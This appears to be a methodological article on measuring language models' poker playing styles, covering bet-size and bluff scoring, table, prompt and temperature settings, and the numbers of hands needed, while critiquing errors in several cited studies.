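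The sum in brackets is the L1 distance. In the 15-bet example, it is 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.50, so the score is 0.75. The two distributions overlap by 75%, so a quarter of the bets would have to move to another bucket to match the reference.

The final score averages across types separately before and after the flop, then combines the two averages, weighted by the number of bets and raises in each phase. A type needs at least ten observations to count. DeepSeek V3.1 scored highest, at 0.79, and Kimi K2 lowest, at 0.36.

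The formula is reasonable, but a score near 0.5 indicates more variety in bet size than Singla and colleagues' guide implies. They suggest that a player who always bets half the pot would score about 0.55, but by their own table that player scores 0.30 on continuation bets and 0.25 on value bets. No single size can score above 0.45 on either.

Small samples also lower a perfect player's score. A player who drew every continuation bet at random from the reference distribution would average only about 0.82 over 15 bets and 0.78 over ten, because so few bets can't fill the buckets in the right proportions. The 0.75 in the worked example is therefore close to what perfect play would produce. A model that makes more bets of a given type has an advantage over one that sizes its bets equally well but makes fewer.

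The distance also doesn't reflect how far a bet is from the right bucket. Moving a quarter of the continuation bets from the 25–40% bucket to the next one adds 0.25, and so does moving them to over 150%, which is a much stranger way to play. The score also doesn't measure which hands go with which sizes, so a player could match the continuation-bet reference exactly while making every small bet with a weak hand and every large one with a strong hand.

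Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the stack depths in the reference are similar but not identical to those in their games. The mismatch is worst late in a session. At blinds of $50 and $100, a player who starts a hand with $1,000, raises to $250 and gets one call from the big blind has $750 left on the flop, with $550 in the pot. The largest possible bet is then 136% of the pot, but 40% of overbets in the reference exceed 150%.

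Raises need their own rule because the same raise can be measured in several ways. In one hand at those blinds, GPT-5.4 called $100, Grok 4 raised to $300, and Claude, who had already posted the $100 big blind, raised to $800. The pot, including the folded small blind, held $550 before Claude acted. The $700 Claude added was 127% of that pot, and its $800 total was 145%. Poker players often measure only the part beyond the call, which is $500 into what would then be $750, or 67%. Poker Arena divides the logged amount, here $700, by the pot. The paper also calls this raise a 4-bet, but it is a 3-bet because only one player had raised before it. The mislabeling has little effect on the score, since the references for the two types differ by only 0.05 on the scoring scale, but it would make the 3-bet rate in a profile wrong.

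### What counts as a bluff

A bluff is a bet or raise made to get a better hand to fold. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) gives the example of a player with the ace and five of spades who hoped for a flush and didn't get it, but can still win by betting if the opponent folds a middling pair. Whether a bet is a bluff depends on the player's purpose, which a log of cards and actions doesn't contain, so programs that count bluffs have to use a substitute for it.

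Poker Arena counts any post-flop bet or raise, including an all-in, as a bluff if the player's equity is below 0.35. Its program estimates equity by dealing out the remaining cards 1,000 times. Some early sessions have no equity figures, so the rule can't identify bluffs in them.

A fixed equity threshold of 0.35 doesn't account for the number of opponents. Average equity is 50% with two players but 33% with three, so even an average hand falls below the threshold in a three-way pot. Calculating equity from the opponents' actual cards can also mislabel value bets as bluffs. A player who bets a pair of kings against a pair of aces is betting for value, but this calculation puts their equity far below 0.35. On the river there are no cards left to deal, so apart from ties the result is either 0 or 100%, and every value bet against a better hand is counted as a bluff. An analyst can avoid this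 by measuring equity against the range of hands the opponent might plausibly hold.

Measuring bluffs by equity can also lead to the opposite mistake, missing an intended bluff. Singla and colleagues present a hand in which Grok 4 bet with ace-eight on a flop of ten, three, two, and bet again when the turn was another two. Grok called its hand "air" in its reasoning and was trying to bluff, but DeepSeek folded a worse hand, king-jack, on the turn. Against those cards, Grok had about 74% equity on the flop and 86% on the turn, far above the bluffing threshold, so its bets would not count as bluffs.

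A semi-bluff is a bet with a hand that is probably behind but has a fair chance of improving. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) contrasts two weak hands in the same position. The seven and six of clubs, with 16% equity, mostly checks and occasionally bluffs. The eight and seven of diamonds, with 24%, bets about 46% of the time because it can draw to a better hand. Poker Arena would count a bet with either hand as a bluff.

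A bluff with more equity needs fewer folds to break even. If a pot-sized bet ends the betting and the hand keeps the same equity against a caller, a hand with no equity needs folds 50% of the time, one with 16% equity needs them 34% of the time, and one with 24% needs them 22% of the time. A profile that combines hopeless hands with drawing hands will make a player who bets many draws look more reckless than they are. Reporting river bluffs separately solves part of the problem, since no hand can improve after the river.

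An accidental bet, made because the player misread their cards or overestimated their chances, looks like a bluff in the log. Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits*, an account of the PokerBattle.ai contest between language models, reports that many apparent bluffs were accidental, with little sign that models deliberately chose weak hands to bluff with. The models did often assume that their opponents were bluffing, unlike the OpenAI models at Liar's Poker. If accidental bets are common, a high bluff rate may reflect poor card reading more than boldness.

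An analyst identifies an accidental bet by comparing the cards with the hand the model described in its reasoning, but the analyst can misread the cards too. Singla and colleagues give the example of a hand in which Kimi K2 bet $180 for value and described its hand as a queen-high flush. They say Kimi mistook an unfinished flush for a complete one. But Kimi held the queen and jack of hearts, and the board was the four, two and six of hearts and the nine of diamonds. Kimi had five hearts, as it had described, so this was an ordinary value bet.

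### Detecting bluffs in Leduc poker

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) compares two ways of detecting bluffs. The players were two game-playing algorithms, not language models. One used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which moves towards equilibrium by adjusting for past regrets. The other was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from experience how much each action tends to win. They trained against each other for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, played here with a full 52-card deck, and then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

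The simpler detector is too broad because it counts every raise with an unpaired card below a ten as a bluff. Eight is the middle rank of the deck, so before the shared card appears, a player with a nine is ahead of most hands the opponent could hold. CFR's supposed bluffs were most common with sevens, eights and nines, and some of those were probably sensible raises.

The other detector uses a better definition, which counts a bet as a bluff if the hand is weaker than an observer would expect from the action and betting has a higher expected value than checking or calling. Unlike a fixed threshold such as Poker Arena's, this definition adapts to the situation, because it compares the hand with the hands that usually take the same action.

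Začiragić and colleagues had to approximate both conditions. They counted a hand as unexpectedly weak if it was more than half a standard deviation below the average strength of hands played with the same action. They handled pairs and unpaired hands separately, and where more than 70% of raises came from pairs, they counted any raise without a pair as unexpectedly weak. They also used payoffs in place of expected values. If those payoffs are the results of individual hands, the detector is more likely to count a bluff that worked than one that failed, which would inflate the success rate.

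CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN under both detectors, but the success rates were similar:

| Player | Opponent folded, simple detector | Opponent folded, statistical detector |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

Whether these rates are good depends on the size of the pot. A bet after the shared card is four chips. If neither player raised earlier, the pot holds four chips, and a bluff that can't win if called needs the opponent to fold 50% of the time to break even. If there was one raise and a call, the pot holds eight, and 33% is enough. The same success rate can therefore mean a loss in one pot and a small profit in another. So a profile should report the sizes of bluffs alongside their success rate, especially in no-limit games, where sizes vary much more.

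### Poker Arena's bluffing score

Singla and colleagues combine four measures into one bluffing score. Success is the share of bluffs after which every remaining opponent folded. Intent is the share in which a language model, acting as judge, found that the player's written reasoning showed awareness of a weak hand. Texture is the share made on boards that the authors class as favourable. The last measure is half the rate of weak calls divided by the bluff rate, where a weak call is a post-flop call with equity below 0.35. Grok 4 had the highest score:

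| Measure | Grok 4's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 of 6 = 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Intent | 6 of 6 = 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Texture | 5 of 6 = 0.833 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| Weak calls relative to bluffs | 0.5 × 0.105 / 0.055 = 0.955 | 0.15 | 0.143 |
| Total | | | 0.827 |

The whole score is based on six bluffs, although the authors require 20 for full confidence. One more or one fewer fold would have changed it by 0.067. With four successes in six attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 30% to 90%, and across that range alone the score varies by about 0.24. Six bluffs at a rate of 0.055 imply about 109 post-flop bets and raises, so Grok, the most aggressive model at the table, rarely bluffed by this definition.

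The success measure does not account for bet size. If opponents fold two-thirds of the time, a half-pot bluff is very profitable, but a bluff of twice the pot only breaks even. A player can improve this part of the score by betting more each time, whether or not the extra folds are worth the extra chips. The score also depends on the opponents, since the same bluffs would succeed less often against players who call a lot.

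The texture measure barely separates good choices from random ones. A board counts as favourable if it has a pair, three cards of one suit, no card above a nine, or at least one ace, king or queen. About 83% of flops meet at least one of these conditions, as do 89% of boards on the turn and 95% on the river. A player who ignored the board would therefore be expected to score about five out of six, as Grok did. The flop of ten, three and two in Grok's example hand is one of the few that don't qualify, although the paper describes it as a favourable place to bluff.

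The last measure is the hardest to justify because it rises with weak calls and falls with bluffs, even though calling with a weak hand is not bluffing. Some of these calls are correct, since a half-pot bet requires only 25% equity, but bad ones raise the score just as much. Without any weak calls, Grok would have scored 0.68, just below the authors' 0.70 threshold for a good bluffer. A model that never bluffs could still receive the full 0.15 if as few as 2% of its calls were weak, because the formula replaces a bluff rate of zero with 0.01.

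The paper's description of the judge is also inconsistent. According to the main text, the judge comes from a model family with no contestant in the games, but the appendix lists it as GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the seven players. The authors cite evidence that language models favour their own family's output, so GPT-5.4's intent score is the most open to doubt. The score is also narrower than "intent" suggests, because the judge assesses whether the player recognised that its hand was weak, not whether it was betting to make a better hand fold. A semi-bluff would normally pass. Even a perfect judge would see only the written reasoning, which may not be the reason the model bet.

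## Choosing the table, the opponents and the prompt

GPT-5.4 entered 32% of hands at Poker Arena's seven-seat table. Rong and colleagues found that it entered about 45% at a six-seat table with five copies of itself. Both figures could be right, because the number of seats, the opponents and the prompt all differed. Every rate and bet size in a profile depends on these conditions, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both played under the same ones.

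Some findings survive a change of conditions. GPT-5.4 was the loosest model in both experiments and Gemini 3.1 Pro the tightest, which suggests that the order of very different models is sturdier than the rates themselves. But the conditions vary a great deal. Three experiments that published playing profiles differ in nearly every setting:

| Setting | Rong and colleagues | Singla and colleagues | Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues |
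|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Six | Seven, fewer if a player loses everything | Two |
| Stack depth | 100 big blinds | 100 at first, then 10 as the blinds rise | 100 big blinds |
| Earlier hands | None | Notebook and running statistics | Full text of up to 99 hands |
| Goal in the prompt | None | Most chips over the long run | Highest expected value, with equilibrium play as the default |
| Written reasoning | Forbidden | Two or three sentences | Required |
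| Illegal action | Call if possible, otherwise fold | Check if possible, otherwise fold | One retry, then check or fold |

The default action in the last row also matters, because the default call that Rong and colleagues use makes a model look looser than it is, whereas a default fold makes it look tighter.

### Seats and stacks

The number of seats has the most predictable effect. The first player to act faces every other player at the table, so it should play fewer hands as the table grows. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 Good Poker Players?* (Gupta, 2023) includes equilibrium charts for nine seats in which the first player raises about 10% of hands. The solver figure for six seats is 17%, and a heads-up player on the button should raise 70% to 85%.

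A table can also shrink during play. In eight of Poker Arena's 50 sessions, one player had lost its whole stack by the end. If that happened before the last hand, the survivors finished at a smaller table, where they should have entered more hands. Singla and colleagues report that Kimi K2 was also eliminated in a ninth session, but they have no result for it there. The other six players' gains and losses in that session add up to zero, so Kimi probably never played in it. An analyst can avoid these problems by recording how many players were dealt into each hand and computing rates separately for each table size.

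Rising blinds cause a similar problem. In the second half of every Poker Arena session, the starting stack is worth 20 big blinds or fewer, so an overall rate mixes two rather different kinds of play. A separate rate for each blind level would be based on about 250 hands per model.

Resetting the stacks before every hand keeps their depth constant. Without resets, early luck affects later style, because a player who doubles its chips in the first hand then plays with a deep stack and the loser plays with a short one. Rong and colleagues seem to have reset stacks too, since players in their sample hands still start with 1,000 chips after more than 400 hands. Their label for this condition, "10bb", means a big blind of ten chips, though a poker player would take it to mean a stack of ten big blinds. They also varied the blinds and stacks to test how models respond to risk.

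### Copies of the same model or a mixture

Rong and colleagues used two kinds of six-player table. At a self-play table, all six players were the same model, and at a mixed table, they were six different models. Each model played 30 blocks of 100 hands in each condition, with the same prompt and blinds.

In self-play, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered roughly 18% to 23% of hands and raised before the flop in 6% to 15%. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and raised in about 21%, so it only called before the flop in more than half of the hands it entered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell between GPT-5.4 and the other three. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 entered and raised significantly more often than in self-play, while Gemini did both significantly less often. The other four models did not change significantly on either measure.

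Rong and colleagues conclude that most of the profiles are robust to a change of opponents, but their test can't establish this. A result that isn't significant can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect a change. The luck of the cards alone makes the entry rate of a 100-hand block vary by about four percentage points, so a comparison of 30 blocks with 30 others will often miss a shift of less than three points. Shifts of that size could change the order of the three tight models, which were only about five points apart. To demonstrate stability, researchers have to decide in advance how large a shift they would ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval for the shift lies within that limit.

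Rong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 and Gemini show a kind of social polarization, in which the boldest model becomes bolder at a mixed table and the most cautious becomes more cautious. A simpler explanation is that the two models faced different decisions. Suppose that all players at a self-play table enter at the same rate from every seat. If that rate is 45%, the three players before the button all fold only 17% of the time. If it is 18%, they all fold 55% of the time. A pot that nobody has entered is a good chance to raise with a moderate hand. When GPT-5.4 moved to a mixed table, more players folded ahead of it, so a sensible player would have entered more hands. Gemini met more bets than before, so a sensible player would have entered fewer. Each model may have kept the same strategy at both tables. Entry rates for unopened pots alone, computed seat by seat, would help to show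 whether they did.

Self-play is a poor neutral baseline because each model plays against copies of itself, so no two models face the same opponents. Rong and colleagues argue instead that self-play isolates a model's own tendencies from the effect of its opponents. Mixed tables are more even, although each model still faces a slightly different set of five opponents. The fairest arrangement is to have every model play the same outside opponents. *PokerSkill* does this, with every agent playing heads-up against the GTO Wizard benchmark, a program that plays close to equilibrium. Because this program makes few mistakes, it gives a model little reason to adapt. A fuller set of opponents would include some weak players, such as the nit and the maniac that SAGE used in Leduc poker.

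### Hands won at the two kinds of table

The change of opponents had a large effect on who won the hands. The average win is in chips, with a big blind of ten:

| Model | Hands won, self-play | Average win, self-play | Hands won, mixed | Average win, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 28 | 8.1% | 163 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0% | 25 | 12.1% | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.9% | 62 | 12.9% | 125 |
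| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 205 | 19.2% | 168 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 165 | 18.7% | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 413 | 30.8% | 130 |

Somebody wins every hand, so in self-play six copies of one model must average a sixth of the wins each, or 16.7%, plus a little for split pots. Rong and colleagues describe the self-play results as similar success by different routes, but the shares would be nearly the same however the models played. The size of the wins is more informative. Multiplying it by the share of hands won shows that about 15 times as many chips changed hands at GPT-5.4's tables as at Gemini's. GPT-5.4 made no overall profit, because its copies were winning the chips from one another.

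The self-play averages are also suspiciously close together. The averages of six independent sets of 30 blocks should scatter by about 0.7 percentage points, but these all fall between 16.7% and 17.2%. One possible reason is that each set consists of the same five stretches of 100 hands, counted once from each of the six seats. Each model would then have 500 deals rather than 3,000, and the blocks would not be independent, although the significance tests assume they are. Other researchers can check this in the logs that Rong and colleagues have published.

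A model can win many hands and still lose chips overall. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of hands and an average of 130 chips per win, which is about 40 chips per hand dealt. If it lost more than 58 chips on average in the hands it didn't win, it finished behind. For Gemini, that threshold is only 14 chips. The table doesn't include average losses, so we can't tell from it which models made a profit.

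Rong and colleagues also report that Gemini won 81% of the hands it entered in self-play, against 40% for GPT-5.4, and attribute this to Gemini's selectivity. Their formula divides all hands won by hands entered, so a walk counts as a win but not as an entry, and walks are common at a tight table. Qwen's results also imply an entry rate of about 32% under this formula, well above the stated range of 18% to 23%.

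### Names and memories

A model may play differently if the prompt names the model it is facing. In Game Arena, the hand history includes opponents' names, so what a model learned in training about "GPT-5 mini" can affect its play from the first hand. To prevent this, Singla and colleagues replace opponents' names with "Player 1", "Player 2" and so on. Their printed sample prompt shows the real names, but Claude's reply to it refers to "Player 3", so the names were probably put back to help readers.

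Even without names, a model can learn about its opponents if the program supplies earlier hands. Rong and colleagues supply none, and their prompt also leaves out the sequence of bets in earlier rounds of the same hand. A model facing a bet on the river is given the size of the pot but not whose bets went into it. This makes decisions easy to compare, but it removes information that any human player would use.

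Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divide each match into episodes of 100 hands and give the model the full text of all earlier hands in the episode. To speed up learning, they reveal both players' cards after every hand, even when someone folded, which is more than players ever see in ordinary poker. An opponent will spot a frequent bluffer within a few hands and may call more often, and the bluffer may bluff less as the episode goes on. An average over the episode would hide such a change, so a profile should give separate rates for the early and late hands.

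In Poker Arena, each model keeps a notebook of up to 16,000 characters, which it can rewrite after every hand. The running statistics in the prompt include the model's own, labelled "table image", and the prompt also includes an instruction to consider how opponents see it. A model can therefore read its own profile while the experimenters are measuring it, and may change its play in response. These statistics are unreliable early in a session because they cover so few hands. In the sample prompt, for example, Claude's entry rate of 33% is based on only three hands.

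Singla and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the notebook carries over between sessions. They say that every session in the main experiment starts with an empty notebook, but they attribute Claude's decision in a hand from session 38 to a note about an opponent that Claude had built up across earlier sessions.

They also tested memory directly. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 each played ten pairs of ten-hand sessions with matching cards, once with notes from earlier play and once without. These are the average results in chips per session:

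| Model | Condition A | Condition B | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.099 |

No difference is significant at the 5% level, and it isn't clear which condition had the memory. The main text says it was A and concludes that memory helped GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi, but the caption of the session-by-session results says it was B, which would reverse both conclusions.

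The experiment also measured chips rather than style, so it can't show whether memory makes a model looser or more aggressive. One hint of an effect is that Claude lost between 35 and 80 chips in each of its ten sessions in condition A, which would fit a player who folds nearly every hand and loses little more than the blinds. Data on how often the model entered pots in each condition would have answered the question.

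### The goal and the wording of the prompt

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues state the goal in their prompt because a model told only to play poker might play conservatively to protect its bankroll, or play to entertain. Professional players helped them write the prompt, which asks the model to maximize expected value and to play game-theory-optimal (GTO) poker by default.

Rong and colleagues give the models no goal. Their prompt requests one legal action and lists position, pot odds and stack sizes as things to take into account. It also describes the task as closed research, not gambling, so that models don't refuse to play. Under this prompt, tight play could reflect risk aversion, an assumption that the goal is to protect chips, or a judgment that folding so often is good poker. The Game Arena prompt rules out the second explanation for a model that follows instructions, but the profile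 then partly measures how well the model knows equilibrium strategy. A study of style would benefit from running both prompts and reporting how much each model's play changes between them.

Gupta ran a similar test on two models that are now long out of date, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The models had to choose between folding, limping and raising at a nine-seat table after everyone before them had folded. The 169 kinds of starting hand and eight possible seats give 1,352 situations. Gupta put each one to ChatGPT ten times and to GPT-4 five times, and recorded the most common answer.

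ChatGPT was tight and often limped. GPT-4 never limped, and from the middle seats onwards it raised more hands than the equilibrium charts allow. Gupta called ChatGPT a nit and GPT-4 a maniac. A second prompt added only a request to base the decision on GTO poker. ChatGPT then almost stopped limping and raised more, which brought it closer to the charts, although it still raised far too few hands on the button. GPT-4, already too loose in the late seats, moved further from the charts. It now raised about 90% of hands on the button, compared with about half in the charts.

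The notation for the cards mattered even more. ChatGPT played reasonably when the prompt listed the higher card first, as in A4s. When the order was reversed, as in 4As, its play became erratic, and it folded strong hands such as a suited ace and queen. Spelling the cards out in words did much less harm. Poker writing nearly always puts the higher card first, so the reversed form was probably rare in the training data. Current models may cope better, but an experimenter can easily check by asking about the same hands in two notations. Gupta's paper is inconsistent about the order used for GPT-4. The text says that the model received the higher card first, while the chart captions say the cards were unranked.

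### Strategy advice and assigned characters

A prompt can also contain advice on how to play. *PokerSkill* takes this a long way. Before the flop, its program identifies which of 12 situations the model is in and inserts the matching table of hands, with the frequency of each action. After the flop, the program classifies the model's hand and the shared cards, and assigns one budget for attacking and another for defending:

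remaining budget = starting budget − sum of the weights of the bets so far

Bets that are larger relative to the pot have larger weights. In a pot with a single raise before the flop, a player who has paired the highest shared card and holds the best possible side card starts with an attack budget of 3 and a defence budget of 4. When the attack budget runs out, the program normally removes betting from the options, and the model chooses from the rest.

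The advice greatly reduced the models' losses against GTO Wizard:

| Player | Ordinary prompt, bb/100 | With PokerSkill, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Rules alone, without a model | – | −13.2 |

Following the rules alone, by always taking the first option on the list, did as well as GPT-5.5 with no advice. Combining the rules with a model did much better than either alone, so the models were choosing well among the options that the rules left open. It is unclear how certain the gains are, because the paper describes its margins of error as one standard error in one place and as a 95% interval in another. If they are standard errors, Claude Opus 4.7's improvement could easily be luck, but if they are 95% intervals, it is probably real.

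These results concern winnings, but the method must also change playing style, because the tables largely determine how many hands the model enters and the budgets limit how often it can bet and call afterwards. If two models follow the same tables and budgets, their profiles will look more alike than the models are. Profiling a model's own habits requires a prompt without strategy advice. Even Poker Arena's prompt doesn't fully meet that requirement, because it includes instructions on reading opponents and planning ahead.

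Another kind of instruction gives the model a character. A description of a personality is much vaguer than the definite rules of play that came with SAGE's characters, and its effect on play may be small. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested such descriptions in a game of conquest similar to Risk, which involves chance and aggression but no hidden cards. It used 50 characters that differed widely in traits such as strategic thinking and willingness to take risks. Four language models took on each character and set numerical priorities for placing armies, attacking and moving, which a program used to pick the moves.

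When the models set the priorities directly, the characters made little difference. The priorities matched the characters much better when the model first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a fixed formula converted its answers into priorities. Licato and colleagues infer that a description alone doesn't change behaviour much. Their models never chose individual moves, so the result may not carry over to poker, where the model chooses each one. But it is a reason to doubt that "you are a cautious player" will produce a cautious profile, and an experimenter who uses such a line should measure its effect.

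### Temperature and reasoning

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If a model would raise with probability *p* and otherwise fold at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* it raises with probability

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

A model that raises 60% of the time at temperature 1 raises 88% of the time at 0.2, and nearly always as the temperature approaches zero. A low temperature therefore exaggerates a model's preferences and removes most of the mixing that equilibrium play requires. These figures hold only when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, temperature also affects the reasoning, so the effect on the final action is hard to predict.

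Gupta tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 and published the charts for 0.2, because they were closest to equilibrium. This is a reasonable way to find a model's best play, but it makes the model's usual play look better than it is. Recording only the most common answer has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. A model that raised each hand 60% of the time would usually appear in the charts as one that always raised.

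Experimenters can't always choose the temperature. The *PokerSkill* experiments used 1.0 because the models' extended reasoning modes required it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues kept each provider's default settings, which show how a model plays as most people would use it but can differ between providers and change without notice.

The amount of reasoning may matter more than the temperature, but the evidence is thin. In Poker Arena, Claude could use up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, GPT-5.4 reasoned at medium effort, and DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max had no extended reasoning. Singla and colleagues therefore can't tell whether DeepSeek and Grok played differently because they are different models or because only Grok had extended reasoning. Testing one model at two reasoning settings, with the same cards and opponents, would settle this.

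The answer format can also limit reasoning. Rong and colleagues forbid commentary, so a model without a separate reasoning mode has to act at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ignored the rule and worked through the hand in writing before it folded. Its profile may therefore combine considered decisions with immediate ones.

Time limits are a further risk for models that reason at length. Poker Arena allows two minutes per action and then folds for the player, while Game Arena allows an hour. Under the shorter limit, a slow model can appear tight because it ran out of time. Retries can also bias the results if a model garbles some actions more often than others, because they favour the actions it formats more reliably. Rong and colleagues allow up to 60 attempts to give a readable answer, and in one hand Claude needed 55 retries to fold a five and a three.

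### Settings to publish

A study of playing style should publish:

- the number of players dealt into each hand, and what happens when one runs out of chips
- the blinds, any antes, the starting stacks, and whether stacks reset before each hand
- the exact version of every model and the dates of play, since Singla and colleagues found that versions changed during their 27 days of data collection
- who sat at each table, how the seats rotated, and whether the prompt named the opponents
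- the full prompt, with at least one complete example exactly as the model received it
- the goal, and any strategy advice, character or request for equilibrium play
- everything the model could see from earlier hands, including notes, statistics and folded cards
- the temperature and other sampling settings, or a statement that the provider's defaults applied
- the reasoning setting, token limit and time limit for each model
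- the treatment of illegal, unreadable and late answers, with a count for each model
- the complete logs, including private cards and retries

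## Playing enough hands

Even under identical settings, a model's figures change from one run to the next because the cards change. A model that is dealt many good hands will enter more pots and probably win more chips. Playing more hands averages out this luck, but some parts of a profile need a few hundred hands and others need tens of thousands.

### The margin on a rate

Suppose a model enters a share *p* of its hands, and each of *n* hands is independent of the others. About 95% of the time, the observed rate will lie within this distance of the true one:

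margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

| True rate | 100 hands | 1,000 hands | 10,000 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±4.3 points | ±1.4 points | ±0.4 points |
| 20% | ±7.8 points | ±2.5 points | ±0.8 points |
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many hands. The difference between two models' rates has a larger margin of error than either rate alone. If each model enters about 20% of 1,000 hands, the margin of error on the difference is 3.5 percentage points.

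Telling two models apart takes fewer hands when their styles differ more. In Poker Arena, GPT-5.4 entered 32.0% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro entered 14.8%. At those rates, about 90 hands per model would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Two models with entry rates of 18% and 23%, the range covered by the three tight models in the self-play experiment by Rong and colleagues, would need about 1,000 hands each for the same chance.

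### Hands from the same session

The formula assumes independent hands, but hands from the same session are linked when models remember earlier hands or stacks carry over. If hands in a block of *m* have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the variance of the rate grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With 100 hands per block, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the variance, so 1,000 hands are worth about 500 independent ones.

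Comparing whole blocks avoids this problem. The standard error is the standard deviation of the blocks' rates divided by the square root of the number of blocks, and the 95% margin is about twice that. Rong and colleagues use blocks of 100 hands for this reason. With 30 blocks and a standard deviation of four points, the margin is about 1.5 points if the blocks are independent.

The precaution made little difference in their experiment. If hands were independent, the share of hands won by a model that wins 16.7% of hands overall would have a standard deviation of 3.73 percentage points between blocks. Gemini's standard deviation in self-play was 3.78 points. Across all six models and both kinds of table, the variance was, on average, almost exactly what independent hands would produce. This makes sense because the models saw no earlier hands and the stacks apparently reset. A model with a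 notebook or a hand history may well behave differently.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues apply a block bootstrap to winnings. A computer draws episodes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the experiment did, and recalculates the result. It does this many times and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The same method works for ratios such as the aggression factor, because the computer can add up the bets, raises and calls in each sample before dividing.

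### Why winnings need far more hands

Win rate is noisier than entry rate because a single hand can win or lose a whole stack, while entry rate records only whether the model entered each hand. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2 won 47 bb/100 over 180,000 hands, with a 95% interval from 40 to 54. That margin of 7 implies a standard error of about 3.6. Since 180,000 hands make 1,800 blocks of 100, the standard deviation between blocks was roughly 3.6 × √1,800, or 150 big blinds. After 1,000 hands, the margin would have been about 94 bb/100, too wide to show whether GPT-5.2, the tournament's winner, was winning or losing.

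An older match appears to have been similarly noisy. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes an 80,000-hand match that the program Claudico lost to four professional players by over 9 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). That is a huge margin by professional standards, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance, which implies a standard deviation of around 130 bb/100.

The noise also depends on style. Grok 4, which re-raised far more than any other model in Game Arena, has a margin of error of 12 bb/100, compared with 4 for the tight Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok would need about nine times as many hands as Gemini for the same precision. In Poker Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 made $3,475 of its $15,730 total gain in one session of 20 hands. After 1,000 hands, only two of the seven models had intervals that excluded zero.

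A model's style therefore takes far fewer hands to measure than its ranking. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2 entered 96% of its hands and Gemini 3 Pro Preview entered 55%, a difference that about 20 hands each would usually reveal. Their winnings also differed greatly, by 62 bb/100, but detecting that difference with the same reliability would take roughly 6,000 hands each.

### Replaying the same cards

Duplicate deals remove part of the luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffled the decks for each 100-hand episode in advance and had two models play it twice, swapping seats and cards for the second run. A model that held aces against kings in the first run held the kings in the second, so adding the two results cancels much of the luck. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice.

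Some luck remains because the two runs diverge once the models act differently. The luck cancels only within a pair, so a bootstrap should draw both runs of an episode together. If the analysis treats the runs as unrelated, the margin of error won't reflect the reduction in luck.

Duplicate deals also make comparisons between profiles more precise. Suppose one model enters the best 20% of hands and another the best 25%. If they are dealt separate cards, the margin of error on the 5-point gap is 3.7 points after 1,000 hands each. If they get the same cards in the same seats, their decisions differ only on the 5% of hands between the two thresholds, and the margin falls to 1.4 points. The margin would shrink less for real models, because they are less consistent and face different bets. The cleanest comparison in a heads-up game is the first decision on the button, because nobody else has acted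 yet.

The margin of error on one model's own entry rate hardly improves, because the two players' cards differ almost as much as cards from two separate deals. It works better to calculate the entry rate for each type of starting hand and weight it by how often that type should occur. A pair of aces, for example, gets a weight of 1 in 221, even if the model received aces more often. In a short experiment, the analyst would have to group similar hands first.

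Vals AI extends the idea of replaying cards to a ten-player table. A seed fixes the shuffles for a 100-hand game, and a seating assigns the models to seats. Ten seeds with ten seatings each make 100 games, or 10,000 hands. Changing the seed varies the cards, and changing the seating stops a model from always receiving the same seat's cards. Varying the seating is useful because the model that finished first in one seating was eliminated early in another.

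Vals AI draws the seatings at random, so a model would occupy only about 6.5 of the ten seats for each seed, on average. Rotating every model one seat at a time would cover all ten. The design also has only ten independent sets of cards, so a bootstrap should resample seeds, not single games. To add a model later, Vals AI reuses 20% of its seeds and substitutes the new model for an old one, so that both receive the same cards.

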